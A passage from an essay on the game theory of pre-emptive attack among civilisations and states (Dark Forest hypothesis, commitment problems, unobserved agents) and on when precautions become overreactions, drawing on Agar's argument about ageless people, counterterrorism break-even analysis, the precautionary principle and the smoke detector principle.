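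The margin of error on the 23% is almost 25 percentage points either way. Kuusela and Roy rely on the contrast with the third row, where attacks never happened, and admit that the exact frequencies are uncertain.

They also conclude that selfish civilisations always create a warlike universe, which is too strong. Their selfish civilisations lose nothing and risk nothing by attacking, so the slightest fear is enough to make them attack. Many of the attacks in the longer simulations did not come from fear. The weaker side was usually so far behind that the stronger side could not plan far enough ahead to see any benefit in attacking. The stronger side still attacked on about half its turns, as one would expect if attacking and waiting looked equally good to it.

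The model leaves out most of the reasons an attacker might hesitate. In it, attacks arrive instantly, never fail against a weaker target and have no witnesses. Kuusela and Roy acknowledge that real civilisations might exchange simple messages such as "I am not a threat", and might not know where the others are.

### Objections to the Dark Forest

The blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, argues that civilisations couldn't easily hide, because space is mostly transparent and a civilisation able to destroy distant worlds could surely build large telescopes or send probes. He estimates that seeing details of one centimetre on a planet ten light years away would take a set of linked telescopes as wide as Saturn's orbit, but seeing details of one kilometre, enough to reveal large structures, would take an array only about 30,000 kilometres wide. If the most powerful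 civilisations killed everyone they could see, humans should already be dead. If those civilisations are all hiding instead, Smith asks which ones would be doing the killing.

Human survival is weak evidence about whether civilisations that listen for radio signals would attack us. Humans have been sending signals for little more than a century, and an attack cannot travel faster than light, so only civilisations within about 50 light years have had time to hear us and strike. Our survival is stronger evidence about civilisations that search for living planets, because they have had far longer to find the Earth.

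A possible answer to Smith's question comes from Noemi Navarro and Jean-Christophe Pereau (2026), who analyse a case in which many civilisations want a newcomer destroyed but each would prefer someone else to do it. Dam reports that as their number grows, the chance that at least one of them attacks approaches 1 − c/v, where c is what a civilisation loses by attacking and v is what it gains if the newcomer is destroyed. If v is ten times c, the chance is about 90%. The forest could therefore be dangerous even if every civilisation is reluctant to attack, but the analysis assumes that they all want the newcomer destroyed.

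Smith also argues that a few aggressive civilisations would give everyone else a reason to hide, but not to become aggressive.

In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that finding a civilisation nearby should make us less afraid of it. One close neighbour suggests that there are many others. If civilisations were typically about 50 light years apart, for example, the Milky Way would contain roughly 15 million. Something must have kept all these civilisations from attacking us. If both sides infer from this that the other is unlikely to attack, they avoid the trap of attacking first as a precaution.

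How reassuring this is depends on what has prevented attacks, which Jebari and Asker leave open. A newly discovered civilisation is fairly safe if civilisations hold back because others might see them attack, but it has lost its protection if they have survived only by hiding.

*Place Your Bets* (Koberlein, 2023) summarises another reply, Steven Firth's argument that the trap arises because both sides put safety before reward. Firth thinks a technological civilisation must have learned to cooperate, and that both sides would gain so much from exchanging knowledge that they should be cautious but hopeful.

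If such gains raise the value of peace in the original game from 100 to 150 for each side, an agent should attack first only if it puts the chance of being attacked above 67%, compared with 25% before. But the two sides would need to communicate to get most of those gains, and Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis doubt they can. Cooperation within a species is also poor evidence of how that species treats outsiders, as human history shows.

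### How repeated dealings can keep the peace

In the games so far, neither side wanted to attack a peaceful opponent. Suppose now that a surprise attack benefits the attacker. In each round, a side gets R = 3 if both keep the peace, T = 5 if it attacks a peaceful opponent, P = 1 if both attack and S = 0 if it is the only one to keep the peace. If they play only one round, attacking is better whatever the other side does. The mathematician John von Neumann argued that a rational player in this position had to attack, but the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other in four decades of Cold War.

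Future rounds can change the calculation. Suppose each side keeps the peace until the other attacks, and then attacks in every later round. Let w be the weight that a side gives to the next round compared with this one. Lasting peace is worth R + wR + w²R + …, or R/(1 − w). Attacking now gives T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Peace is at least as good when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

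With these payoffs, w has to be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. If a round lasts a year, w is about one minus the agent's effective discount rate. An agent with no pure time preference and a life expectancy of 50 years has a w of 0.98, and the 100,000-year agent has one of 0.99999, so both should keep the peace easily. The 50-year agent would do so even if the payoff from a surprise attack were as high as 101, which is about the payoff from 34 years of peace. For the 100,000-year agent, the payoff from attacking could be as high as 200,000, or about that of 67,000 years of peace.

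A patient agent still has to worry about an impatient opponent. A ruler who expects to lose power within months might have a w of only 0.4, and so should attack. The arrangement also depends on the victim surviving to retaliate. If a surprise attack can kill the victim, the attacker may never face a second round.

### Why a long horizon can also favour attack

An attacker that permanently removes its rival benefits every year from then on. In 2000, the economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas argued that caring more about the future can make war more likely, because a victory today brings a lasting advantage.

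Suppose a year of peace beside a rival is worth 3, and a year without the rival is worth 3.1 because the agent no longer has to pay for guards. A war to remove the rival is certain to succeed but causes a one-time loss of 1,000. Removing the rival would gain the 50-year agent only 5 in total, so that agent should keep the peace. The 100,000-year agent would gain 10,000, or 9,000 after subtracting the loss from the war.

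The risk of dying in the war also matters more the longer an agent lives. The 100,000-year agent should attack only if that risk is below 2.9%. Even an agent with a far longer life should not accept a risk above 3.2%, because it would be risking its whole future for a gain of one part in 30.

The numbers are more troubling if the rival itself has a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the agent. If the agent counts only its own years of life, the highest chance of dying in the war that it should accept equals the share of yearly welfare it would give up for a perfect wall. With no pure time preference, that is 9% for the 100,000-year agent and 91% for the 10-million-year agent.

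These limits are far too high because the calculation omits how others would react to the war and what the rival would lose. If the war frightened others enough to raise the yearly chance of an attack from them by one in a million, the agent would gain nothing. If the rival has 100,000 good years ahead of it, and the agent gives those years only a tenth of the weight of its own, killing the rival counts as a loss of 10,000 years. That is more than the 9,100 years the agent would gain, even if the war carried no risk. An agent that can build a wall for 5% of its welfare also has no reason to accept a larger chance of death to get the same safety.

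### When the rival is growing stronger

James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states ever fight. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing cannot make a binding promise not to use that power later. Robert Powell developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In Dam's summary, a declining state fights when its rival's power grows by more in one period than the two sides could gain by avoiding war.

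Suppose two states share a yearly harvest. War destroys 10% of all future harvests, and the winner gets the rest. The older state would have a 70% chance of winning today but only a 40% chance in ten years, when its rival will have finished growing.

If the older state attacks today, it can expect 70% of the remaining 90%, or 63% of all future harvests. After ten years, the rival could expect 54% by fighting and would accept no less in peace, so the older state could keep at most 46% from then on. The rival might promise it more, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. The most the rival can do is hand over the whole harvest during the ten years before then.

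If both states discount the future at 5% a year, that is enough to prevent an attack. The older state values peace on those terms at up to 13.5 harvests and war at 12.6. If both have 100,000 years ahead and no pure time preference, it values peace at about 46,000 harvests and war at 63,000. Ten years of tribute are worth little compared with what it could lose afterwards, so it attacks.

Tribute could keep the peace between such long-lived states only if the shift in power took about 38,000 years. A shift that looks slow to humans could therefore still cause a war between agents that expect to live very long. To avoid war, they would need a way to make promises binding, such as leaving the older state in control of weapons that the rival could not easily destroy.

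States do not always take opportunities to attack first. According to Kuusela and Roy, many people in the United States after the Second World War wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. The United States did not attack, even though it kept a clear advantage throughout the 1950s. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war between the two countries, though one case cannot show that preventive attacks are usually a mistake.

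### Attackers and helpers nobody has observed

Civilisations unknown to the attacker may witness an attack. Janne Korhonen argued in 2013 that this risk should deter civilisations from attacking without provocation. An attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies its target, hits it and destroys it, and no other civilisation responds. As Dam explains, even an attacker that is 95% sure of each of these four conditions has about a 19% chance of facing punishment. Chao Yu made a similar point in 2015 using Liu's image of hunters. A hunter who shoots a child may attract the attention of better hunters, so a civilisation that finds another would be safer avoiding contact than attacking.

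In a preprint, Dam formalizes this worry as a theorem. Dam also examines 16 earlier analyses of whether to strike first and finds that ten, including Kuusela and Roy's simulation, assume that everyone who might act is already known.

In Dam's model, an agent has located another and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Time consists of a first step and n later steps. If nobody attacks or helps the agent during a step, it survives that step with probability a. The agent wants to survive as long as possible, so the value of a course of action is the expected number of steps that the agent lives to begin. The agent can never be sure that it has found everyone nearby. Anyone it has missed might attack it, help it survive or strike the agent it has located, possibly in response to its choice.

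Suppose that striking would give the agent m more steps than doing nothing if no unobserved agent acted. In the worst case, unobserved agents attack it because it struck, but would have helped it if it had done nothing. The strike still gives it more than 1 + a steps, since no attack can kill it before then. Doing nothing gives it at most 1 + a + a(n − 1) steps. The strike can therefore cost it no more than a(n − 1) steps. If z is the probability that an unobserved agent acts, the expected advantage of striking is at least

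(1 − z)m − z × a(n − 1).

This cannot be negative as long as z is no larger than

m/(m + a(n − 1)).

Striking is better below that threshold, whatever else the agent believes about those it has not observed. Dam proves that above the threshold, some possible belief favours doing nothing. The same formula applies to any two courses of action, unless the agent already knows that one of them would kill it. The threshold is always below one half, because m is always smaller than a(n − 1).

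Dam's main example is a known aggressor, which seems to be the best case for striking. The aggressor will attack in every later step, with a 99% chance of killing the agent each time. The agent's strike has a 90% chance of success, and a is 0.9. Over two later steps, the agent begins 2.63 steps on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so m is 0.722 and the threshold is 0.445.

| Later steps | Threshold if unobserved agents may help | Threshold if they never help |
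|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls in the middle column because a helper can make the agent almost certain to survive every step. Over 200 later steps, striking adds only about 7.3 steps, since the agent would soon die of something else, whereas a helper could add nearly 180. If no one ever helps, the threshold hardly changes. If help can raise the agent's chance of surviving a step to only 95%, the threshold over 200 later steps is about 0.3.

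The threshold becomes tiny only when the horizon is much longer than the life the agent could expect without help, so the last row does not apply to every long-lived agent. With a at 0.9, the agent in that row can expect to last only about ten steps without help, and 200 steps is about 20 times that. If the 100,000-year agent faces the same aggressor, counts each year as a step and looks 100,000 years ahead, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.36.

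The threshold for striking the aggressor also depends on how far away unobserved agents are, because they cannot respond to an act before learning of it. Over six later steps, the threshold is 0.398 if the nearest unobserved agent can respond in the first, 0.525 if it cannot respond until the third, and 0.768 if it cannot respond until the fifth. But the agent cannot rule out a closer one that it has not observed, so it cannot be sure that the higher thresholds apply.

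Unobserved agents can also make a strike turn out well for surprising reasons. In another of Dam's examples, two hostile agents are nearby, and each can attack only once. The strong one has a 99% chance of killing its target, and the weak one has a 10% chance. If the agent does nothing, the strong one attacks it and the weak one does not notice it.

If the agent strikes the neighbour it has located, it reveals itself to the weak attacker, which attacks it first. The strong attacker then has to allow for the chance that the agent is already dead, which lowers the value of attacking it from 0.891 to 0.803. The strong attacker can get 0.847 by attacking someone else, so it does. The agent can expect to begin 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, rather than 1.97 if it does nothing, even though the neighbour posed no danger and the agent threatened neither attacker.

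The example works only if the strong attacker's other target is worth between 0.803 and 0.891, and the agent cannot see either attacker when it decides. The example therefore gives the agent no reason to strike, but it does show that striking even a harmless neighbour could prolong the agent's life in some circumstances.

Dam recommends no course of action. The thresholds limit arguments for collaborating or doing nothing as much as arguments for striking. They also allow for beliefs that few agents would have reason to hold, such as near certainty that strangers will protect the agent if it does nothing and kill it if it strikes. An agent with evidence about how others treat aggressors could reasonably choose a course even if it thought someone unobserved would probably act. But its case would have to rest on that evidence, which the Dark Forest argument does not include.

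## When precaution becomes overreaction

An agent that strikes first puts much of the burden of its safety on others. An agent can also give up too much itself to stay safe, and a long life may make that mistake more tempting. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that people who stopped ageing would give up most of what makes life worth living to stay alive.

### Driving to the cinema

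Agar was answering Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who wants to end ageing and thinks people could then live for 1,000 years or more. *Who Wants to Live Forever?* (2011), a review of Agar's book, quotes de Grey's cheerful description of such a life: 40 years as a journalist, 20 years of retirement until golf loses its novelty, then retraining and 40 years as a rock star. This assumes that the extra years would be as good as the best years people have now, and few people would want to live for centuries as a tortoise, even if they stayed conscious throughout.

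Agar thinks the extra years would be much worse than de Grey expects. *Life in Over-abundance* (Bhattacharya and Simpson, 2014) sets out his reasons. Without ageing, accidents and injuries would become the main causes of death. A fatal accident now takes away less than 80 years of life, but would then take away centuries. Everyday pleasures would be no better than they are today, so people who weighed them against the danger would avoid even slightly risky activities, such as driving to see a film. They would also give up swimming in the sea, climbing and skiing, which people enjoy partly because they are a little dangerous. Agar predicts that ageless people would retreat to their homes and to virtual worlds, and that the fear of death might dominate their lives.

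*Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes its figure for road deaths from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill: one death per million drives of 500 miles. At that rate, a ten-mile round trip to the cinema carries a one-in-50-million risk of death.

The estimate of one death per million drives of 500 miles is probably too low for the United States. *Life Extension and Risk Aversion* (Stolyarov 2013) puts an American's chance of dying in a car accident at about 11 in 100,000 a year. If that estimate were right, a person would have to travel 55,000 miles a year to run this risk. American drivers average about 13,500 miles a year, so the risk per mile is roughly four times as high. The table shows how much the trip shortens life expectancy at each rate.

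| Expected life remaining | Cost at one death per million drives of 500 miles | Cost at four times that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 32 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 1,000 years | 10.5 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 100,000 years | 17.5 hours | 70 hours |

Someone with 1,000 years left can still go to the cinema. The risk of dying on the trip takes an average of 10 minutes off their life, or 42 minutes on American roads, so the evening only has to be better than one at home by more than the value of that time. An agent with 100,000 years left loses an average of 17 hours and should usually stay in, because few films are worth that much life. Agar is therefore right about extremely long lives on today's roads, but not about the lifespan de Grey has in mind.

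Agar demands too much when he says that a film would have to be over a hundred times better for an ageless person's trip to see it to be as uncontroversial as ours. As Bhattacharya and Simpson reply, the benefits of everyday leisure far outweigh its remote risks for most of us. An ageless person's trip could therefore lose much of that advantage and still be worth taking. Bhattacharya and Simpson add that an ageless person would also lose a great deal by giving up all risky activity.

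### Making the journey safer

Safer travel can reduce the risk of dying on the road without keeping people at home. Stolyarov expects people with long lives to demand it, especially in the form of self-driving cars. He says human drivers' poor decisions cause over 90% of accidents. If automation prevented nine deaths in ten, the trip would reduce the 100,000-year agent's life expectancy by 1.75 hours instead of 17.5. Bhattacharya and Simpson also note that deaths per mile in the United States had already fallen to a fifth of their 1950 level.

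A long life makes such safety improvements much more valuable. At the lower of the two risks, each year of weekly cinema trips shortens the 100,000-year agent's expected life by about 38 days, so a town full of such agents could justify giving up to about a tenth of its yearly welfare to make those trips safe. Today's towns have far less reason to do so, because a year of the same trips shortens the expected life of someone with 50 years left by only 27 minutes.

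Stolyarov argues that longer lives make people more careful, citing the long decline in violent crime, smoking and road deaths as people came to live longer. He acknowledges that economic growth and better technology contributed to the decline, so it is only weak evidence for his claim.

Green, in *Radical Life Extension*, fears that ageless people would become so averse to risk that society would stop developing. Stolyarov answers that people who fear bodily harm need not fear other losses. An entrepreneur who goes bankrupt with millennia left to live can spend a few decades earning the money back and try again. This argument is convincing for financial risks, but it doesn't apply to work that requires people to risk their lives, such as testing a new kind of aircraft.

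Green also observes that people sometimes die willingly to save others or to defend what they believe is true. An agent with such commitments shouldn't measure every risk in years of its own life.

### Whether people would be afraid

Bhattacharya and Simpson mainly object that people don't respond to remote risks as Agar's argument requires. If they did, the young would be more careful than the old because they have more years to lose, but surveys and experiments find the opposite. Agar notices the problem himself, remarking that the young should be the ones watching reruns of soap operas in the safety of their lounges.

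People also tend to believe that misfortunes happen to others, and most drivers consider themselves safer than average. Even when people know the odds, they struggle to decide whether one in 100,000 is a large risk or a small one. Most people ignore the danger of an ordinary drive. Bhattacharya and Simpson think ageless people would do the same and avoid a great deal of worry.

Agar might reply that ageless people would be different, perhaps because unusually anxious people would choose the treatment or because having it would make people more anxious about death. Bhattacharya and Simpson accept that anxious people might sign up first, but point out that such people are already preoccupied with death. They also see no sign that health-conscious people, who act deliberately to live longer too, worry more than others about remote risks. Better tools for calculating risk would also change little,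 because anyone with a calculator and the internet can already estimate the danger of a bicycle ride.

These are good reasons to doubt Agar's prediction, but they don't show how an ageless person should act. Ignoring the danger of driving does little harm to someone who will die within a century. Stolyarov calculates that at today's American death rate, a person who would otherwise live for 10,000 years has a 33% chance of avoiding death on the road. Ageless people who kept ignoring the danger would feel calm, but most of them would die in accidents they could have prevented.

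Bhattacharya and Simpson also argue that Agar's case undermines itself. If people weigh risks rationally, the option of not ageing cannot make them worse off, because those who dislike a cautious life can refuse the treatment or keep skiing. This argument works for a person choosing alone, but it is weaker if other people's choices restrict what that person can do. De Grey himself expects a society without ageing to outlaw driving because it endangers others.

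People might still choose the treatment hastily and regret it. Bhattacharya and Simpson answer that any treatment we can now imagine would have to be repeated regularly, so an anxious patient could stop. Stopping might bring peace of mind, but it would guarantee the loss the patient feared, that of centuries of life.

Agar may also worry that merely having the option would make people anxious. Bhattacharya and Simpson doubt this because people usually enjoy good things first and think about losing them only later, just as someone admiring a view does not normally worry about going blind. They also deny that people who want longer lives have abandoned human values, since humans have always used technology to change the conditions they live in. But they agree with Agar that someone who stayed in a death-proof bunker indefinitely would miss a crucial part of being human.

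### Break-even analysis

A precaution is an overreaction when, by the agent's own values and evidence, the agent gives up more for it in total than the expected loss it prevents. An agent may know roughly what it would give up but have little idea how likely the threat is. The agent can then use break-even analysis to calculate how likely the threat would have to be for the precaution to be worthwhile.

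Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, applied this method to American spending on domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They calculated the yearly benefit of a measure as

(successful attacks per year without it) × (loss per attack) × (share of the loss it prevents).

Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the break-even rate:

attacks per year = cost/(loss per attack × share prevented).

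They estimated that yearly spending had risen by $75 billion, leaving out private spending and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They assumed that older measures and public vigilance would prevent 50% of the losses and that the new spending prevented another 45%. For attacks that each cause $100 million of damage, the break-even rate is $75 billion/($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year, which is more than four a day.

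*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) repeated the exercise for a wider range of attacks, this time assuming that the new spending prevented 50% of the losses.

| Kind of attack | Estimated loss from each | Break-even rate without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting at Fort Hood, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
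| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb in a major port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

Even if the new spending prevented every attack, the break-even rates would fall only by half. By comparison, 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States came to light in the 12 years after 2001, and these terrorists killed 19 people.

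Insurance premiums are a rough check on the probabilities. In 2009, the median firm in one survey paid $9,541 a year to insure a $303 million property against terrorism, which suggests that insurers put the yearly chance of its destruction below one in 30,000. But the government had agreed to bear part of the insurers' losses, so the actual chance may be higher than the premium suggests.

Some critics reject comparisons between terrorism and ordinary accidents. BloombergQuint's *Stop telling me how dangerous my bathtub is* argues that household accidents are small, unrelated events whose total barely changes from year to year, whereas a single terrorist attack can kill thousands. A low average over a few quiet years is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. Lawfare's discussion of the column includes a comparison with American house prices, which had not fallen nationally for more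 than 50 years before 2006 and then collapsed.

This is a strong objection to counting recent deaths, but break-even analysis can allow for huge attacks. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) puts the chance of an attack as large as 11 September somewhere in the world after 1968 at 11–35%. That range implies between one such attack a century and one every three or four centuries. To break even, the spending would need to prevent three such attacks every four years in the United States alone.

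A nuclear attack is the best remaining justification for the $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears one should spend the money specifically on preventing nuclear terrorism. They also discuss Vice President Dick Cheney's rule that a 1% chance of al-Qaeda having a nuclear weapon should be treated as a certainty. Under their 2011 assumptions, the spending would break even only if the chance of a bomb exploding in a crowded American city were 3.3% a year, whereas Cheney's 1% was the chance of possession alone.

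Mueller and Stewart (2021), in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, respond to the objection that attacks are rare because the precautions work. They answer partly from their earlier work. The new measures would have to prevent about 150 Boston-sized bombings a year to justify their cost, and plots were already rare in the months after September 2001, before most of the measures were in place. Officials have also claimed to have stopped plots they cannot disclose, but when a *Washington Post* reporter asked for even general descriptions, she received none. This evidence makes it hard to believe that the precautions prevent enough attacks to justify their cost, though it doesn't prove that they had little effect.

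Mueller and Stewart think some counterterrorism measures may be justified. The FBI's counterterrorism work cost about $3 billion a year. If it prevented 90% of the losses, it would break even if an attack like 11 September would otherwise happen once every 60 years, which they concede some people might find plausible. They also think stronger cockpit doors are worth the money but air marshals are not.

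An agent can therefore overreact by adding a measure that isn't worthwhile in itself, even if the defence as a whole still is. Suppose the 100,000-year agent faces the usual one-in-a-million yearly attack. An outer wall takes 1% of its yearly welfare and stops 60% of attacks. An inner wall takes another 4% and stops a further 15%.

| Defence | Value of the agent's future, in good years |
|---|---|
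| None | 90,900 |
| Outer wall | 95,200 |
| Both walls | 92,700 |

Both walls together are better than nothing, but the inner wall costs more than it saves. The agent should check each layer separately.

Break-even analysis also helps when the agent cannot estimate the threat precisely. If a perfect wall takes 2% of yearly welfare, the 100,000-year agent breaks even at an attack hazard of about one in five million a year. The wall is therefore worth building whether the hazard is one in a million or one in a thousand, and the agent needs a better estimate only if the hazard might be below one in five million.

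### How officials avoid the comparison

Mueller and Stewart describe several ways American officials kept probabilities out of their decisions. One was to focus on the worst case. Another was a scoring system that gave a target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, plus up to 20 for the likelihood of one, so a site with no chance of being attacked could still score 80.

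Officials also ranked targets against one another without asking how large any of the risks were. New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack, but it is also more likely to suffer a tsunami, and that comparison alone doesn't justify building a sea wall around New York.

An agent with a very long life could make the same mistake with its list of threats. The attack might be the greatest remaining danger to its life and still be too small to justify a particular defence. Under the share formula, the agent can give up more of its welfare when a threat makes up more of its total danger, but the defence still has to add enough life to make up for the welfare lost.

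### Risks that the precaution creates

The downsides of a precaution include any new danger it creates. Mueller and Stewart report an estimate that extra delays and costs at American airports caused 500 or more additional road deaths a year by leading people to drive instead of fly. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* estimates that the inconvenience of screening and people's fear of flying together caused 2,300 additional traffic deaths up to the end of 2003. Travellers who drove because they were afraid of terrorists were also taking a precaution, and for many of them driving was more dangerous than flying.

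A long-lived agent should subtract the dangers a wall creates before deciding what the wall is worth. A perfect wall might remove a one-in-a-million yearly risk of fatal attack but have a two-in-a-million yearly chance of collapsing and killing its owner. If the agent would live 100,000 years on average without either risk, this wall would shorten its life expectancy from about 90,900 years to about 83,300. The agent would be better off without the wall even if it were free. A defence that provokes a neighbour can also add more danger than it removes.

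Staying at home has dangers too. Mueller and Stewart mention that about 320 Americans a year drowned in their bathtubs. An agent considering giving up a trip to the cinema should therefore compare the risk on the road with the risk of what it would do at home instead.

### Becoming a survival machine

A precaution may keep an agent in existence while removing everything it wanted to preserve. For example, a civilisation that fears alien invaders might reason that natural selection favours civilisations that care only about surviving and spreading, so any civilisation that spends resources on art or friendship will eventually lose to one that does not. It might then consider giving up every aim except survival and spreading before the invaders arrive.

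Suppose a civilisation fears invaders who would replace everything it values with machines that only survive. If it makes the same replacement itself as a defence, it brings about the disaster it is trying to prevent. It would do better to decide on reflection what it considers good, then divide its resources between enjoying those things and defending them. It can accept a slightly higher risk of invasion if that lets it achieve much more of what it wants.

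The plan reduces the hazard in the formula for the value of the future, but it also reduces yearly welfare to zero, so the future's value is zero however long the machines last. A civilisation that also valued mere survival would have some reason to agree to the plan, but it would then have little to fear from the invaders' way of life.

Temporary sacrifice is easier to defend. If 1,000 years of complete austerity would make the 100,000-year agent permanently safe from the attack, the agent would lose 1,000 good years and gain about 9,100. Becoming a survival machine for 1,000 years is much riskier than living austerely, because an agent that cares only about survival has no reason to restore its old aims afterward.

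Green raises a similar problem for human societies. As natural deaths become rarer, murder and war will account for a growing share of deaths, and new weapons may make them more destructive. He thinks that preventing every rogue state or individual from using such weapons would require totalitarian control. People under such control may lose much of what made their lives worth protecting, and a government with that much power can also kill them. A growing share of deaths from murder does not by itself mean that people face more violence. Murder would make up nearly all deaths if it were the only danger left, even if it were far rarer than today.

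### The precautionary principle

Many people accept the precautionary principle, the idea that when a danger is serious enough, an agent should act without waiting for reliable probabilities. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration: where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people disagree with this, but it leaves open how much to spend. Under strong versions, people should restrict any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters prove that it is safe.

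The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Mueller and Stewart quote a similar complaint from the security analyst Bruce Schneier, that a nuclear power station could melt down if we build it, but if we don't, we might run short of power and society might collapse. In Sunstein's view, people think the principle gives them guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

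A strong precautionary principle would forbid the agent with the wall from leaving the attack unopposed. It would also forbid building the wall, because that might alarm a neighbour, and spending the next century gathering evidence, because the attack might come in that time.

Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for possible catastrophes to which people cannot assign probabilities. Under this principle, people should consider choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad (maximin), but they should still take account of what the precaution costs and any catastrophes it might cause.

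The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set stricter conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), drawing on John Rawls's account of when maximin is reasonable. The agent must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face possible outcomes it cannot accept if it chooses any other option. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined disasters.

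These conditions distinguish a wall that takes 2% of the agent's welfare from a bunker that takes 90%. The agent has little to gain by refusing the wall, but refusing the bunker could make its life ten times as good, so Gardiner's principle does not recommend the bunker.

But maximin gives a mortal agent no reason to build the wall. The 100,000-year agent may die in an accident tomorrow with or without one, so the worst outcome is equally bad either way. The agent can avoid this result by considering the attack separately from other dangers. But if it does that for every danger, it may give up 2% of its welfare many times over and overlook the dangers that its precautions create.

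In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel replied that critics like Sunstein had left out proportionality. He argued that a usable version of the principle states how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution should follow. It must not also forbid the precaution it recommends. If several precautions pass this test, the agent should prefer the less costly ones.

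Suppose an agent's precautionary rule calls for action against any catastrophe with a scientifically plausible cause. If a wall meant to stop an attack could plausibly provoke a fatal war, the rule cannot justify building it. The rule could still justify keeping a distant backup copy that threatens nobody. If the backup could also plausibly lead to catastrophe, the agent would have to require stronger evidence before acting against any danger, including the original attack.

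Steel's account of the precautionary principle answers the objection that the principle must forbid everything. But it leaves the agent to decide how much evidence to demand, and a small change in that standard can lead to a different precaution. An agent with even rough probabilities should therefore prefer to compare expected losses. Steel's consistency requirement is useful with or without probabilities, because it makes the agent scrutinize the precaution as closely as the threat.

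### False alarms

An agent that often prepares for attacks that never come may still be acting sensibly. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explained why in *The Smoke Detector Principle* (2001). People put up with smoke detectors that go off when they burn the toast because they could die if a detector stayed silent during a fire. Nesse argued that natural selection shaped defences such as vomiting, fever and fear in the same way. These defences usually do much less harm than they prevent, so a well-designed body will often produce them when they are not needed.

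Suppose that responding to an alarm costs 1 and always prevents the attack, and that an attack on an unprepared agent costs 1,000. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, the agent should respond when

1,000p > 1,

which means at any probability above 0.1%. If the agent receives 1,000 alarms that each have a 0.5% chance of being real, it should respond to all of them. It will pay 1,000 and prevent five attacks on average, which would have cost 5,000. About 995 of the alarms will be false, but the agent will not have overreacted. If each alarm had only a 0.05% chance of being real, responding to them all would still cost 1,000 but would save only 500. That would be an overreaction, even if one of the alarms happened to be real.

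The longer an agent expects to live, the lower the probability of a fatal attack at which it should respond. If responding uses up one day's worth of welfare, an agent with 50 good years ahead should respond to probabilities above one in 18,000, and an agent with 100,000 good years ahead should respond to probabilities above one in 37 million. But if alarms are so frequent that responding to them uses up half the longer-lived agent's welfare, it has only 50,000 good years to protect, and its threshold doubles.

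The threshold also rises if the response is unreliable or harmful. If the response prevents only half of the attacks, the agent in the first example should act above 0.2%. If the response is to attack a suspected enemy, a false alarm may kill someone innocent and start a war. An agent that rates this harm at 500 should act only when the probability is above 50%. The smoke detector principle therefore gives much less support to shooting through the door at every strange noise than to locking it.

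Human fears are a poor guide to when a very long-lived agent should take precautions. Natural selection shaped these fears in ancestors who lived for decades and faced predators and infections. They may be too weak for a slight danger that recurs for 100,000 years, and too strong for one that is vivid but almost impossible.

An agent can improve its estimates by keeping a record of which alarms were real. Suppose it gave each of 1,000 alarms a 1% chance of being real, and all were false. If the estimates were right and the alarms were independent, the chance of this would be about one in 23,000, so the agent has probably been rating its alarms too high. If it had given each alarm a 0.1% chance, the same record would have a 37% chance and would be very little evidence that the estimates were wrong. The chance of an unbroken run of false alarms would fall to 1% only after about 4,600 of them.

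Governments rarely learn from such records. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who noticed that politicians who support extravagant security can never be proved wrong. If no attack comes, they say the measures worked, and if one does, they say the country needs more. Politicians who want to spend less will take the blame for any later attack. An agent that wants to avoid this trap should write down how many attacks it expects with and without a defence before building it.
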